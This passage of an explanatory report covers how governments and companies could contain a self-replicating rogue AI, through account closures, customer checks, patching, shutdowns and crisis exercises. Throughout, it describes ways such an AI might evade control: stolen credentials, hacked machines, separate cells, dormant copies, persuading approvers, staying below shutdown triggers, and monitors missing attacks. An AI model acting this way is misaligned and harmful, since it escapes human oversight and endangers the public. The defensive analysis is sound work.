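Investigators could start from an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The internet provider or cloud company can usually match the address to a customer. However, an AI can send its traffic through machines it has hacked. Investigators would then have to trace each machine in turn, possibly across several countries, and would fail if one owner had kept no records.

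Barnett and colleagues also suggest looking for text written by the AI, perhaps using a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. But the software that runs a model usually adds the watermark, so a copy running on its own software could leave it out. They write that in the best case, the AI would have spread to only a few data centres that are easy to locate. If it were running on home computers or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), finding every copy might be effectively impossible.

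#### Closing the accounts

Once a cloud company knows which account to close, it can stop the copy within minutes. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to data-centre controls such as kill switches for chips. They give their lowest readiness grade to software that monitors chip activity and to controls on consumer computers.

If investigators find several copies, closing one account may warn the others, so it could be better to wait and close all the accounts together. A population that doubles every two weeks grows by only about 10 per cent in two days, which is worth accepting if investigators can find many more copies in that time. But two days is too long to wait if the copies are attacking a hospital.

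Gruetzemacher's least severe class of response includes measures that affect at most one data centre. He thinks a system that has spread further is probably in many data centres, rather than just two or three. The next class includes shutting down whole cloud regions, which would also cut off shops, hospitals and other customers. Good records of who is using which chips could help defenders avoid this by letting them close 50 accounts instead of shutting down a region.

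#### Limiting the spread

Barnett and colleagues recommend strict identity checks for customers of cloud services, online financial services and websites where an AI could hire people. Some checks could require customers to prove they are human. They also suggest using publicity campaigns to ask people not to cooperate with rogue AIs.

A proof-of-humanity check shows that a person opened the account, but not who uses it afterwards. An AI could pay somebody to pass the check, or use an honest customer's account. OpenAI's agents relied heavily on stolen credentials, and an intruder with a stolen login never faces the check. Discovery then depends on the customer questioning the bill or the cloud company noticing unusual activity.

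#### Freezing payments

Banks can freeze accounts that a rogue AI uses, and the companies that issue some cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar can freeze those coins. Nobody can freeze bitcoin, but exchanges can refuse to convert it. Freezing funds works more slowly than closing a cloud account, because it takes effect only when the AI's server rent is due, but it makes each additional copy of the AI harder to pay for.

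Rogue AIs are hard to tell from ordinary cloud customers. Suppose 100 of a million customers are rogue AIs, and an automatic test catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The test would flag 99 rogue AIs and about 10,000 honest customers. Freezing all those accounts would hurt roughly 100 honest customers for each rogue AI caught, so companies would need a quick second check and a way for customers to appeal.

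### Customer checks in current US rules

Banks have had to verify their customers for decades, a practice called "know your customer", or KYC. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a similar requirement for cloud companies. *Know Your Cloud Customer* (Egan, Simon and colleagues, 2024) explains that American providers would have had to identify, assess and track their foreign customers. BIS could also have restricted dealings with people or places linked to cyberattacks.

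The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, listed it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from an identity-checking company, still described it as unfinished in 2026 and predicted a one-year grace period after the final rule is published. Even if BIS issued that rule now, companies might not have to comply until the end of 2027.

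BIS introduced a different rule on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced AI chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said the aim is to stop customers from getting round export restrictions by using American chips remotely in third countries.

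This rule would do little to stop a rogue AI. It applies only above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power in which an H100 is about 15,800 units. The threshold is around 760 H100s, enough to run 47 copies of the trillion-weight model. The rule also would not cover an AI that rented chips through a front company in Britain or Canada, however many it rented.

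The rule may still help indirectly because it gives data centres a reason to find out who ultimately owns their customers. It also counts linked data centres together, so a large customer can't avoid the rule just by spreading its work among them. The ownership records would also be useful in an emergency. But according to Morrison Foerster, the rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including an export category for model weights.

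### The debate about shutting down every copy

In 2024, AI safety researchers debated online whether the world could completely shut down rogue AIs of roughly human ability. One side argued that buying computing power was the easiest step to block. A rogue AI might get money through crime, which is hard to prevent, but to spend it on computing power it would have to deal with companies that governments can regulate. The more copies it ran, the easier it would be to detect. It would also have far less computing power than the leading developers, so it would struggle to keep up with their systems.

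The other side thought there were too many chips to police. An AI could pay people to buy gaming chips in shops, or set up fake start-ups to order more powerful ones. It could then rent space from data-centre landlords who ask few questions, or put some servers in an ordinary office building. If it organised itself into hundreds of separate cells with different security arrangements, police who found one would learn little about the others. One participant had rented 24 H100s the week before without any identity check.

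Even a very large model wouldn't necessarily need a large data centre. In one rough estimate, a model of ten trillion weights would be split among 20 servers with eight H100 chips each. Each server would hold some of the model's layers and pass its results to the next, sending only about 32 kilobytes for each token (a word or part of a word). With a connection of one gigabyte per second, the servers could work at 20 to 25 per cent of full speed.

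An AI could therefore rent the servers from 20 companies, each of which would see only one small customer. But the copy would stop working if any of the 20 closed its account. If each account had a 5 per cent chance of closure in a given month, the copy would have only a 36 per cent chance of running all month without interruption. The servers would also exchange large amounts of data day and night, which a network provider might notice.

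The two sides disagreed mainly about whether rogue AIs could be eradicated, and both were fairly optimistic about containing them. Those who doubted that a full shutdown was possible still expected defenders to deny rogue AIs most of the world's chips, and thought the AIs' position would worsen as governments controlled new chips more carefully. They did not claim that rogue AIs could get even 5 per cent of the world's chips, or take over the world without much greater abilities.

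A small share of the world's chips could still support many copies of a rogue AI. If there were 20 million chips like the H100 and defenders kept 99.9 per cent of them out of its reach, the remaining 20,000 could run 1,250 copies of a trillion-weight model. The harm could range from minor to disastrous, depending on what each copy can do.

#### What has changed since 2024

The doubts about a full shutdown now look stronger. In Palisade's tests, open models copied themselves onto other machines. One of them, Qwen3.6-27B, needs only one chip, which rents for roughly $730 to $1,460 a month. A cloud company that checked only customers renting 16 chips would miss it. A system of that size is less capable than a leading model, but many copies could still do a lot of damage.

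There are also many more chips. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. Most new chips go to large data centres, but older ones become cheaper and may end up with small companies that keep poor records.

On the other hand, the incidents of 2026 have given companies a reason to watch their systems more closely, and companies now know more about what a group of AI agents looks like in their logs. This helps most with systems on well-run networks and does little about a server in somebody's office.

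### Making machines harder to take over

Customer checks don't stop an AI that breaks into other people's machines. Barnett and colleagues suggest large-scale red-teaming, in which friendly attackers look for software flaws before a rogue AI can use them. The software's maker then writes a fix, and the machines' owners install it. Installation is often the slowest step, as Code Red and Slammer showed. Publishing a fix can also help an attacker, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

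Patching only some of the vulnerable machines may be enough to contain a rogue AI. If the AI spread only by trying random machines through one flaw, and each compromised machine led to two more on average when every machine was vulnerable, the spread would start to die out once owners had patched just over half of them. A capable AI would probably search for the remaining machines more methodically, so owners would need to patch more. Partial patching also would not stop an AI from attacking a particular target that still has the flaw, such as a power company's control system.

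#### Separating networks

Operators can protect important machines that are hard to patch by disconnecting them from the internet, which is known as air gapping. Malware can still reach these machines by other routes. Around 2010, the Stuxnet worm reached the control systems of an Iranian nuclear site, probably on a USB stick.

A data diode is a more convenient alternative for some systems. It has a light transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so a power station can send its measurements out but nobody can send commands in. No software flaw can turn the receiver into a transmitter. But a worker could still carry an infected USB stick past it. The station would also have to give up remote control, which many operators rely on to save money.

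#### Switches and restarts

Gruetzemacher wants the physical switches for power plants to work regardless of any cyberattack, and to require two people to prove their identity in person before a restart. If one person could authorize the restart, an AI could get the power turned back on by deceiving a single employee.

Staff need to know when to use a physical switch. If an AI falsified the readings in the control room, they might see nothing wrong. Simple gauges that don't rely on the computer system would make the switch much more useful.

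#### Tying models to particular hardware

Developers could also design a model to run only on specific hardware, so that a thief who copied the weights couldn't use them elsewhere. This would make escape far less valuable. But Barnett and colleagues give the idea their lowest grade for readiness, and it wouldn't affect the capable models that anyone can already download and run.

### Safeguards that rest on physical and mathematical limits

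Most of these measures assume an attacker that defenders can roughly understand. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a 2025 proposal for RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater look for safeguards that would still work against a superintelligence, and suggest basing them on the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Gruetzemacher's case for resilience draws on this idea.

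The method comes from security engineering. Engineers start with primitives, which are basic building blocks based on a physical or mathematical fact. They combine these into protocols, which are procedures for tasks such as sending a secret message, and add practices that keep the procedures usable. They judge the result against a threat model, a description of exactly what the attacker can do.

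Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add protection. They take their encryption keys offline, block radio signals with metal shielding, adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad.

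#### Why intelligence can't break a one-time pad

In a one-time pad, the sender shifts each letter of the message by a random amount that only the sender and receiver know. If Alice shifts the letters of STOP by 5, 12, 3 and 20 places, starting again at A after Z, she gets XFRJ. But shifts of 1, 5, 9 and 16 would turn WAIT into XFRJ as well. Every four-letter message has some set of shifts that produces XFRJ, and all sets are equally likely. The coded message therefore gives AIvan, however intelligent, no information about the original except its length.

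This guarantee holds only if the shifts are truly random, as numerous as the letters, shared between Alice and Bob beforehand, and never reused. The pad also protects only secrecy. If AIvan guessed that the message was STOP and could alter it on the way, it could make Bob read WAIT instead. Alice and Bob can prevent this with a separate authentication code, whose security can also be guaranteed mathematically. But AIvan could still read the message on Alice's screen if it had broken into her computer.

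Mathematics can therefore make one part of a system extremely secure, but engineers still have to protect everything around it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that each layer of defence makes the attacker use more time, energy or computing power and makes detection more likely, which gives people longer to respond. They don't claim that perfect defence is possible.

### Persuadable people and neglected machines

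The most obvious objection is that an AI could get around the encryption by persuading someone to give it access. Years before today's models existed, Yudkowsky played games in which he was an AI trying to talk a human guard into releasing it. He won some and lost others. A superintelligence would probably be more persuasive than he was.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and may expose the attacker. An organisation can also require several people to approve an important action, or divide a secret among them. One way to divide a secret between two people is to make it the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, then give each person a different point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so neither person can work out the secret alone, but together they can draw the line. Curves extend this method to larger groups.

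If an AI had a 20 per cent chance of persuading each person and needed three particular people to approve an action, its chance of success would be 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. But if any three of ten people could approve the action, and the AI could approach all ten, its chance would rise to about 32 per cent. About eight of the ten would typically refuse, so the AI would succeed only if none of them raised the alarm in time. Organisations often add extra approvers so that work can continue when someone is ill, and they may not realise how much this weakens security.

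The calculation also assumes that each person decides independently, but a convincing fake emergency might fool all three at once. To make that less likely, the approvers could work in different places and check the facts through separate channels.

Approval schemes do less to stop an AI from getting ordinary help, because a landlord who rents an office to a strange company or a freelancer who installs a server breaks no security rule. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's reply is therefore more convincing about protecting a power station than about keeping hardware from a rogue AI.

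Old machines are another weakness. Factories and hospitals use equipment for decades, often after its maker has stopped issuing fixes, and replacing it all would take years. Defenders can put such equipment behind a data diode or disconnect it, starting with the machines that could do the most harm. This is a reasonable approach for a few thousand critical sites if defenders have several years to prepare. It can't protect every home computer, and it offers little protection if a superintelligence arrives before the work is done.

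Gruetzemacher adds that governments may improve security only enough to stop human attackers. He wants new laws and standards to be designed for an AI adversary from the start. That would cost more, but it would also protect against criminals and foreign spies, so the money wouldn't be wasted if no rogue AI ever appeared.

### What engineers have yet to test

Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of many tools for halting AI, but their emergency list has no ratings. They do not estimate how long it would take to trace a rogue AI across several cloud companies, or how many copies a search would miss. For his larger-emergency measures, Gruetzemacher assumes that the AI depends on infrastructure that authorities can reach and control. He says defenders have to check this in each case, because a sophisticated system may have moved to consumer devices.

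Vermeer and Heitzenrater's proposal is harder to test because nobody has a superintelligence to test it against. Engineers can still test the safeguards against the best current AI systems and human attackers. These tests can show that a safeguard isn't good enough, but they provide much less evidence about whether it would stop something far more capable, except where a mathematical proof covers the whole attack.

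A government team could test the simplest part of resource denial now. With the companies' advance consent, it could try to rent 16 chips under false names from each of 50 cloud companies and record how many companies asked for proof of identity. At $2 per chip per hour, a day's rental from all 50 would cost less than $40,000. The team could then report each account as a suspected rogue AI and measure how long the company took to close it.

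## Extreme measures against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide

Each company has to close accounts and patch machines separately. If a rogue AI had copies in dozens of countries and threatened millions of lives, a government might want a way to reach all the copies at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three such measures: nuclear explosions at the edge of space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI that attacks the rogue system. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) quotes Vermeer as saying that people "throw out these wild options" as if they were viable, and he wanted to know whether they were.

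He chose measures that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. That excludes local steps such as cutting the power to a data centre. He also assumes that the AI can act in the physical world, can survive without human maintainers, and is dangerous enough to justify measures that do enormous damage.

### Nuclear explosions at the edge of space

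A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires and antennas. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre. At that strength, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy the small components attached to it. A slower part of the pulse can also wreck long power lines.

However, most of the computers a rogue AI would use are indoors. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse tenfold, so the same antenna would pick up only about 50 volts. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks large data centres, the most obvious targets, may be especially well shielded.

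The strong part of the pulse also covers a fairly small area. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse exceeds three quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, at that strength would take about 150 explosions. The explosions would need gaps between them because each one disturbs the atmosphere that produces the pulse, and nobody knows how long those gaps would need to be. An AI that survived the first explosions could use the gaps to prepare for the rest.

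The pulse would probably do its worst damage to the power grid, which people need as much as the AI does. An AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover before people could. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and fire back. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. It is most practical against a short list of known data centres, but authorities could cut power to those instead.

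### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate, but it wouldn't remove any of them. The internet has no central switch, so Vermeer considers three ways to disrupt it, which a government could combine.

| Target | Who would have to act | What would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, which directs data between networks | Nearly all the large backbone companies, most of them probably outside the US | Routes through smaller and private networks |
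| Domain names, which stand for numerical addresses | 12 organisations, nine of them American | Saved records and direct use of the numbers |
| Physical links | Operators of more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables | Satellites, private links and connections within countries |

Networks constantly send one another announcements of which addresses they can reach. If the companies that run the internet's backbone all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Egypt's government did something similar nationally in January 2011, when it ordered providers to disconnect and kept most of the country offline for five days. A worldwide shutdown would require control of companies in many countries, and some networks would automatically treat the withdrawals as faults and try to reverse them. A capable AI might also set up its own routes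 through machines it controlled.

The United States has more influence over domain names. But many networks keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after a shutdown. A rogue AI could also store the numerical addresses it needed and do without names, so the shutdown would hurt people much more than it would hurt the AI.

Vermeer considers it physically impossible to cut every link in time. A less ambitious plan, cutting off the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables, would probably disrupt most traffic. This might help more than it seems, because AI models are large. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about three months to send. Copies of the AI could still exchange short messages at that speed, so a partial shutdown would do more to stop them from multiplying than from working together.

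Payments, traffic control and many industrial systems also depend on the internet, and the people trying to remove the AI would have to organise the search without it. Vermeer thinks disrupting routing or domain names might be feasible for a while, but he doubts it would stop a clever AI from communicating.

### AI that hunts or crowds out the rogue system

One of the two kinds of defensive AI Vermeer describes is "digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up computing power to keep it from the rogue AI. They would need to break into machines and keep changing to avoid removal. Ideally they would have a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find it and use it against them. They would also slow down every uninvolved computer they reached, including those in hospitals.

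A "hunter/killer" AI would instead search for the rogue system and delete it. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* proposed an earlier military version of this idea in 2018, in which agents would hide on an army vehicle's computers and destroy hostile software, since soldiers may lack the time or skill to do it. Unlike those agents, which would guard their own side's machines, a worldwide hunter would have to enter other people's computers.

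The main difficulty is that a hunter AI may lose if its makers restrict it, and become a second rogue AI if they don't. Byrnes saw the same problem with AI guardians. Vermeer thinks more computing power could make up for the restrictions, since governments could give the hunter whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to rely on machines it had hacked.

Contests between AI agents give some idea of how a hunter program might fare against a rogue AI. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 of them, in which defending agents patched 54 per cent of the security flaws and attacking agents got in through 28 per cent. But when defenders also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A hunter on a hospital's network would face similar demands.

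Vermeer rates defensive AI as the most likely of the three options to work, though still highly speculative. He suggests using it first, then an internet shutdown, with nuclear explosions as a last resort. But the measures could interfere with one another. A defensive AI that hunts the rogue one spreads through the same networks that a shutdown would cut, so after a shutdown it could work only on machines it had already reached.

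### How much a desk study can establish

Nobody has tried any of these measures against an AI, so Vermeer had to work from what engineers know about electronics and networks. That is enough to settle some points that anyone can check, such as that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, or that most of the organisations behind the domain name system are American. Listing a plan's assumptions can also show that it is unlikely to work, because all of them must hold.

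Researchers can't determine from a desk study how much equipment an electromagnetic pulse would destroy. The United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in 1962, and some streetlights went out in Hawaii, but today's electronics are very different. Vermeer thinks the effects are probably unknowable without setting off another weapon. Researchers also can't establish from a desk study how well an AI that doesn't exist yet would find its way around a broken internet.

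His pessimism is most convincing for a country acting alone and without preparation, because that is the case he studied. He argues that if governments planned with their partners beforehand, they could respond locally and regionally in many places at once, with less collateral damage. He also concludes that the lack of good tools makes prevention extremely important.

### Three classes of containment

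Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, places measures like these at the upper end of his scale, which is based on how much infrastructure the responders have to disrupt.

| Class | Against an adversary | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one facility | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes and human checkpoints |
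| 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks and withholding compute | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and limits on compute |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Coordinated shutdowns in many countries |

Gruetzemacher thinks authorities should move to a higher class of measures when the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what the measure would cause. This keeps the response proportionate, but the damage so far can be a poor guide to what a growing threat will do next. If leaders wait for the harm to match what a power cut would cause, the AI may no longer need the grid by then.

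Cutting grid power may not stop the machines. In two recent cases, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), lists cutting grid power as the last of six steps because it is the most costly and least precise. Colgan and colleagues think it would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that investigators have already located, but even then they call it a weak backstop.

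#### Why accidents and adversaries need different triggers

For accidents, Gruetzemacher wants automatic circuit breakers, partly because they are politically cheap: financial markets, power grids and nuclear plants already use them.

An adversary could exploit an automatic rule by staying just below the level that triggers a shutdown, or by triggering one on purpose to cause chaos. Gruetzemacher therefore wants officials to authorise each step against an adversary, with more senior officials deciding on more drastic steps. He borrows this from the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy, which were meant partly to signal resolve to an enemy. For rogue AI, the steps serve mainly to keep the response proportionate and make sure the right person approves it.

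He generally opposes automatic triggers for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so harmful. But he allows an exception for cases where people can no longer give orders. An automatic shutdown with an extremely high threshold might then be better than none, and operators who couldn't reach anyone in authority might follow instructions agreed beforehand.

In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall describes one way, suggested by Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, to make a circuit breaker disconnect systems when it fails. Each data-centre chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. An AI couldn't keep such a chip running just by blocking the order to stop. But a broken cable could accidentally shut down a whole data centre.

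### Removing the AI before lifting the shutdown

If people restored power and networks after a successful shutdown, the AI might start again even if it had hidden nothing, because many servers automatically restart the programs they were running before. Gruetzemacher recommends bringing machines back in a "safe mode" that lets staff examine them before they resume normal work. A contained AI that was still running might also try to deceive or persuade the people looking for it.

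Dormant copies are more dangerous because they could return after everyone had relaxed, with knowledge of how the first attempt failed. Even a very good search would probably miss some. If there were 500 dormant copies and a scan had a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, it would miss five on average and have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding them all. In the earlier epidemic example, five missed copies were enough to make a new outbreak almost certain once people relaxed their defences.

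Gruetzemacher thinks hunter AI would be more useful at this stage than during containment, because hunter AI can't immediately cut off a system's power or network access. Authorities could also replace one restriction with a less disruptive one. For example, they could disconnect the networks before turning the power back on, so that hospitals had electricity but any surviving copies stayed isolated.

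The surest way to remove the AI would be to replace the computers and network equipment, which would make it almost certain that the AI was gone, provided nobody restored it from an old backup. But the factories that make new equipment themselves need power, networks and computers, so replacement would be extremely slow after a worldwide shutdown. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's existence. A hidden AI would avoid attention, and people would be strongly tempted to reconnect the old machines.

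### Recovery and the decision to act

A long search for surviving copies would make recovery harder. According to Gruetzemacher, even a few days without digital systems could cause severe shortages, because supply chains depend on them. Losing electricity would quickly endanger people on life support. He would prioritize restoring government, digital infrastructure, finance and supply chains. He also thinks even a quick recovery could be bad if it left power in too few hands or made it harder to respond to the next incident.

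Preparation could reduce the harm from these measures. Gruetzemacher would start with food, since researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He would then look at medicines and energy. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for an AI shutdown that disrupts their daily work.

Gruetzemacher argues that preparation would also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown in time. Suppose a shutdown would certainly work. It is worth ordering if

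chance that the threat is real × damage it would do > cost of the shutdown.

If the threat would do 100 units of damage and a shutdown would do 40, leaders should act once they think there is more than a 40 per cent chance that the threat is real. If food stocks and backup systems cut the shutdown's damage to 10 units, the threshold would fall to 10 per cent. If the shutdown had only a 50 per cent chance of working, both thresholds would double.

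This would also make the threat of a shutdown more credible, which Gruetzemacher thinks might deter an AI from attempting a takeover. The threat might equally lead the AI to wait until it no longer depended on the grid.

The argument depends on leaders weighing costs in this way. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives discourage using a kill switch, even one that is easy to build, because a shutdown has operational costs and may help competitors. Stockpiling food wouldn't make a company less afraid of falling behind its rivals.

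### The problem of false alarms

The most drastic measures need very strong evidence, and collecting it takes time. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm once a year, while a real worldwide rogue AI appears once a century. When the alarm goes off, the chance that it is real is only about 1 per cent. Investigators then look for further evidence. If every six hours they find something that doubles the odds that the threat is real, they will reach different levels of confidence at these times:

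| Confidence leaders require | Findings needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 4 | 24 hours |
| 40 per cent | 7 | 42 hours |
| 99 per cent | 14 | 84 hours |

If the response window is 36 hours, only leaders willing to act on a 10 per cent chance of a real threat will be in time. Preparation can therefore decide the outcome even if it doesn't improve detection. But after four findings, the chance that the threat is real would still be only about 14 per cent, so about six in seven shutdowns ordered at that point would be mistakes. After a few mistaken shutdowns, people might refuse to cooperate with the next one.

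Real evidence would probably be less reliable than the evidence in this example. Several findings might come from the same falsified log, and Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could deceive the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. The clearest evidence would come only at the highest level of the warning scale from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, when few containment options remain.

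Monitoring more activity doesn't necessarily help. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows mathematically that if a screening system collects more and more data without changing its alert threshold, false alerts eventually become inevitable. Raising the threshold reduces them but lets more real attacks through. Monitors already miss many attacks. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes an Anthropic test of a monitor on 40 simulated attacks designed to be hard to catch. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

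Acting on an alarm can do more harm than good, even when the response is far milder than turning off a country's electricity. *RESCUE* (2026) studied alarms that stop a failing robot and reset it. One alarm had a false-alarm rate low enough that a perfect detector with the same rate would have been worth using. But this alarm missed some failures and detected others late, so acting on it raised the cost of each completed task.

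Authorities can make better use of uncertain evidence by starting with reversible measures. They can restore a network connection in hours if the alarm was false, but they can't undo a nuclear explosion. A limited measure may also give them more time to investigate. If cutting a few large cables slowed the AI enough to extend the window for action from 36 to 48 hours, leaders who required 40 per cent confidence would reach it with six hours left.

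## Government plans and crisis exercises for a loss of control

No leader has yet had to decide whether to shut down a country's networks because of a rogue AI, but RAND rehearsed that decision in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that each group struggled to work out who had attacked the United States, and that many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the time they knew.

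### Four rehearsals of a rogue AI attack

Each run lasted two hours and had between 11 and 14 participants, who needed no preparation. They played the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven who had held senior posts. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

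When the game starts, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and the control systems for water and power. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

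All four groups argued about who was behind the attack, because the response depended on the answer. If it was China, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly ask for while mobilising against China.

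Suppose the advisers thought there was a 60 per cent chance that China was responsible, a 30 per cent chance that a rogue AI was and a 10 per cent chance that terrorists were. If they acted on the most likely explanation, there would be a 40 per cent chance that they had threatened a country whose help they needed.

Participants therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military networks, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

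All the groups wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they didn't know which ones those were or whether the government could arrange it with the owners. They had no list of infrastructure to unplug, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors. In the second half of the exercise, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups also discussed what to tell the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared the public would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

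Participants wanted three things to be ready before such a crisis:

- People who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system and trace an attack to its source. Most of the experts work for AI companies, so the government might have to borrow them.
- More resilient infrastructure, with secure communications and backup systems.
- A detailed plan for finding compromised machines, tracking them and shutting them down.

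### How much the exercise can tell us

The participants' pessimism partly reflects how RAND wrote the scenario. The agents had already spread worldwide by the time participants learned about them, so the exercise provides no evidence about whether an earlier response would have worked. At the start of the second half, RAND also told participants who was responsible. In a real crisis, investigators might take much longer to find out, or might blame the wrong party. After Hugging Face cut off its intruders in July 2026, OpenAI took a week to realise that they were its own agents.

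The exercise is better evidence about what is missing from government plans. If former senior officials ask for a list of systems to disconnect and nobody has one, the government should probably write one, even if the scenario is unlikely. All four groups also had the same trouble with attribution, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one group.

RAND's exercise is a weaker guide to what a real cabinet would decide. RAND wrote the scenario, invited the participants and picked out the main issues from its own notes. In the third run, 11 of the 12 participants were analysts, nine of them junior. RAND plans to repeat the exercise and may give participants some of the capabilities they asked for, such as fast attribution. If participants with fast attribution still struggled, that would suggest attribution was not the main obstacle.

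An exercise like this also can't measure how fast a response would be, because participants only have to say that they would call the cloud companies. Officials could measure this by calling the companies' emergency contacts without warning on a Saturday night and timing how long it takes to reach someone authorized to close an account.

### What a national plan has to settle

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early outline of what the US government would need, noted that the country's National Preparedness Report did not cover risks from AI. It recommended written plans for specific scenarios and regular drills. Later work adds many of the details, and together these proposals cover a crisis from the first warning to recovery.

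#### Hearing about the problem

Most early warning signs would appear inside AI companies. In one of Wasil and colleagues' scenarios, employees fear that a new model threatens national security but don't know whom to tell or whether anyone would take them seriously. The researchers propose a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, regular government interviews with developers' staff, and inspectors based permanently inside the companies, as in the nuclear industry. Somani and colleagues would add legal protection for whistleblowers.

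None of this helps much with models that anyone can download, because people can modify and run them where no developer is watching. The first warning about such a model is more likely to come from a cloud company. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments and compute providers work together to look for signs of rogue replication.

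#### Deciding that it is an emergency

A plan needs thresholds for when a warning sign counts as an emergency. Somani and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks differ on how to escalate a risk. A threshold based on deaths or financial losses is easy to write into law, but a growing number of rogue AI copies may have done little damage by the time they become hard to stop.

Thresholds based on whether developers still control their AI would trigger a response sooner. For example, a plan could define an emergency as an agent running on machines its developer can't switch off, or a developer being unable to account for a copy of a model's weights. A duty officer could check either condition without knowing the AI's goals.

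#### Declaring it

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that international coordination on AI is close to impossible at present, so countries should prepare for a crisis that might change this. It calls for emergency powers that activate automatically under conditions governments define in advance. Gruetzemacher worries that an adversary could exploit automatic triggers. The two positions are compatible if the trigger gives officials the powers but lets them choose which to use.

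The plan also has to name the person who decides, and a few deputies. If only one official can decide, and that official can be reached within an hour nine times out of ten, one emergency in ten begins with a delay. Adding two equally reachable deputies who can also decide reduces that to about one in 1,000, provided that the same emergency doesn't cut off all three.

#### Having the legal power to act

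Chatham House says emergency powers should let officials demand data quickly and temporarily restrict how a company operates. It wants courts to limit these powers and the government to be open about using them, so that they don't become a way to bypass democratic control.

Government powers to stop a rogue AI need to cover data centres, network operators and payment companies as well as developers. A developer can obey a shutdown order within minutes, but that does not stop copies on other people's machines.

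Someone must also be able to find out what happened. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have a government agency coordinate emergency containment, then use legal powers to investigate the cause. METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI gave it access.

#### Contacting the people who can help

Many of the people who would have to respond have never worked with emergency planners. Chatham House recommends cross-border teams of technical experts, similar to those the World Health Organization sends to disease outbreaks. It suggests starting with allied countries' AI safety institutes, which already test models together.

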